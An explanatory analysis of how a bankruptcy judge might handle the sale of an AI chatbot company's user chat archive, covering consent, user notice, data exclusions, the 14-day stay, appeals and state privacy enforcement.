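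A ban on training with old chats would probably meet the most resistance. If the judge thought the ban went too far, he could instead allow training only on the chats of users who agree to it. That wouldn't affect anyone's access to their conversations.

**Notice.** If the judge signed an order on December 8 and the company emailed its users by December 11, they would have about 20 days to export or delete their chats before the expected closing. 23andMe's last notice had to reach customers only two days before closing. An email would protect people who have forgotten about the app much better than a blog post would, and it would not delay the sale. It would also help the buyer, because users who got an email would find it harder to argue later that the order doesn't bind them.

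**Opt-in.** Requiring consent would hurt the business less than it might seem if the company asked people when they next opened the app. Estimates of its audience range from 12 million to 20 million users a month, so most people who matter to its revenue would see the question within weeks. Most of the other 140 million or more would never answer, and their chats would not go to the buyer. The buyer could not train on those chats, and it would lose some users who returned after a long absence to find their stories gone.

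The judge could exclude some data from the sale, such as messages that users wrote before they turned 18, or accounts that nobody has opened for two years. He could also exclude old IP addresses and location data, which users don't need in order to continue a conversation. The risk scores are a harder case because they are among the most sensitive items in the archive, but the new owner might need them to recognize a user who has talked about suicide before.

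Postponing the sale past December 31, the contract's deadline, would need the buyer's cooperation. The estate could probably afford a short delay. If the judge let the Disney sale close first, the $12.5 million that Disney still owes would cover about six weeks of losses at the August rate. That might be enough time for an expert to check the company's records of what its models learned from, which Jones wanted done before any sale.

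**Refusal.** The judge could block the sale of user data altogether, as Smalley reported in October. That would not protect the chats permanently, because the company could return with a revised contract or turn to Immersive. If the case became a liquidation, a trustee would take control of the archive and could try to sell it under the same section of the law. Users might lose the app in the meantime, and the estate would have fewer people to keep the chats secure. Refusal makes most sense if the buyer rejects reasonable conditions and no other bidder will accept them.

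### The stay and an appeal

Bankruptcy rules stay a sale order for 14 days after the judge enters it, unless the judge shortens or waives the stay. Companies commonly ask for a waiver so they can close immediately. An order entered on December 8 would take effect after December 22, which leaves time for the planned closing. If the judge entered the order after December 16, the full stay would last through December 31 or beyond, and the parties would need a waiver or a new deadline.

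The states would have the same 14 days to appeal to the federal district court in Delaware. An appeal does not stop the closing, so they would also have to ask for a longer stay. The court would consider how likely they were to win, whether the transfer would do irreparable harm, how a delay would affect creditors, and the public interest. The states would have a strong argument about harm, since a transfer of data is hard to reverse. But the court could require a bond to cover creditors' losses if the buyer withdrew, and even a bond of a few million dollars might discourage some states.

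Once the sale closes, a successful appeal would probably do little about the chats already transferred. Under section 363(m), reversing a sale order does not affect the validity of a sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court had put the order on hold. The rule exists because bidders would pay less if a court could later take their purchase away.

In 2023 the Supreme Court held that section 363(m) does not take away appeals courts' power to hear such cases. The states could therefore still win a ruling that the sale should have required consent, but it would be hard to find a remedy that leaves the sale intact. New limits on training might qualify, but Smirks and Pangs would argue that it paid for chats without those limits and that adding them would undo part of its bargain.

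For this reason the 14-day stay matters more here than it would in the sale of a warehouse. If the judge waives it, the company could hand over the chats before another court has read the states' filings. The 23andMe judge left ten days between his opinion and the earliest closing date so that the states could seek a stay. Judge Shannon could do the same without endangering the December 31 closing if he rules soon after the hearing.

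### What the states can do after closing

A sale order cannot permit Smirks and Pangs to break the law in future. From the first day, state attorneys general could demand documents from the company, investigate it and sue it over its own conduct.

Kentucky already has a law that would cover the new owner, the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act, which applies to whoever controls Kentuckians' data. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies alleges violations of this act and other state laws, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary website. The act gives a company 30 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. That works for a broken opt-out form, but it does little good if the company has already given the chats to somebody else.

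The states could enforce privacy duties faster if the sale order included them. A bankruptcy judge can interpret and enforce his own orders, so if the buyer ignored a duty, the states could go straight back to Judge Shannon instead of proving a new case under 42 different sets of laws. The order should specify who may enforce the duties and for how long, because the bankruptcy case will eventually end, and the privacy ombudsman's job will end before that.

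Penalties for the company's past conduct would have to come from the estate, and claims for them can be large. After 23andMe's sale, 42 states settled their bankruptcy claims over its 2023 data breach for $150 million, according to the law firm Orrick's newsletter, *State Attorney General Update* (2026). That is about $22 for each of the 6.9 million customers affected worldwide, though a bankrupt company may pay only part of a claim's face value.

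Claims of that size would be about four times the $37.2 million in new cash that the two sales should bring Character Technologies' estate. They could leave less for the families who sued over harm to their children. In a liquidation, the law reduces this conflict by ranking penalties behind ordinary creditors' claims. The states could also agree to that ranking in return for stronger privacy terms.
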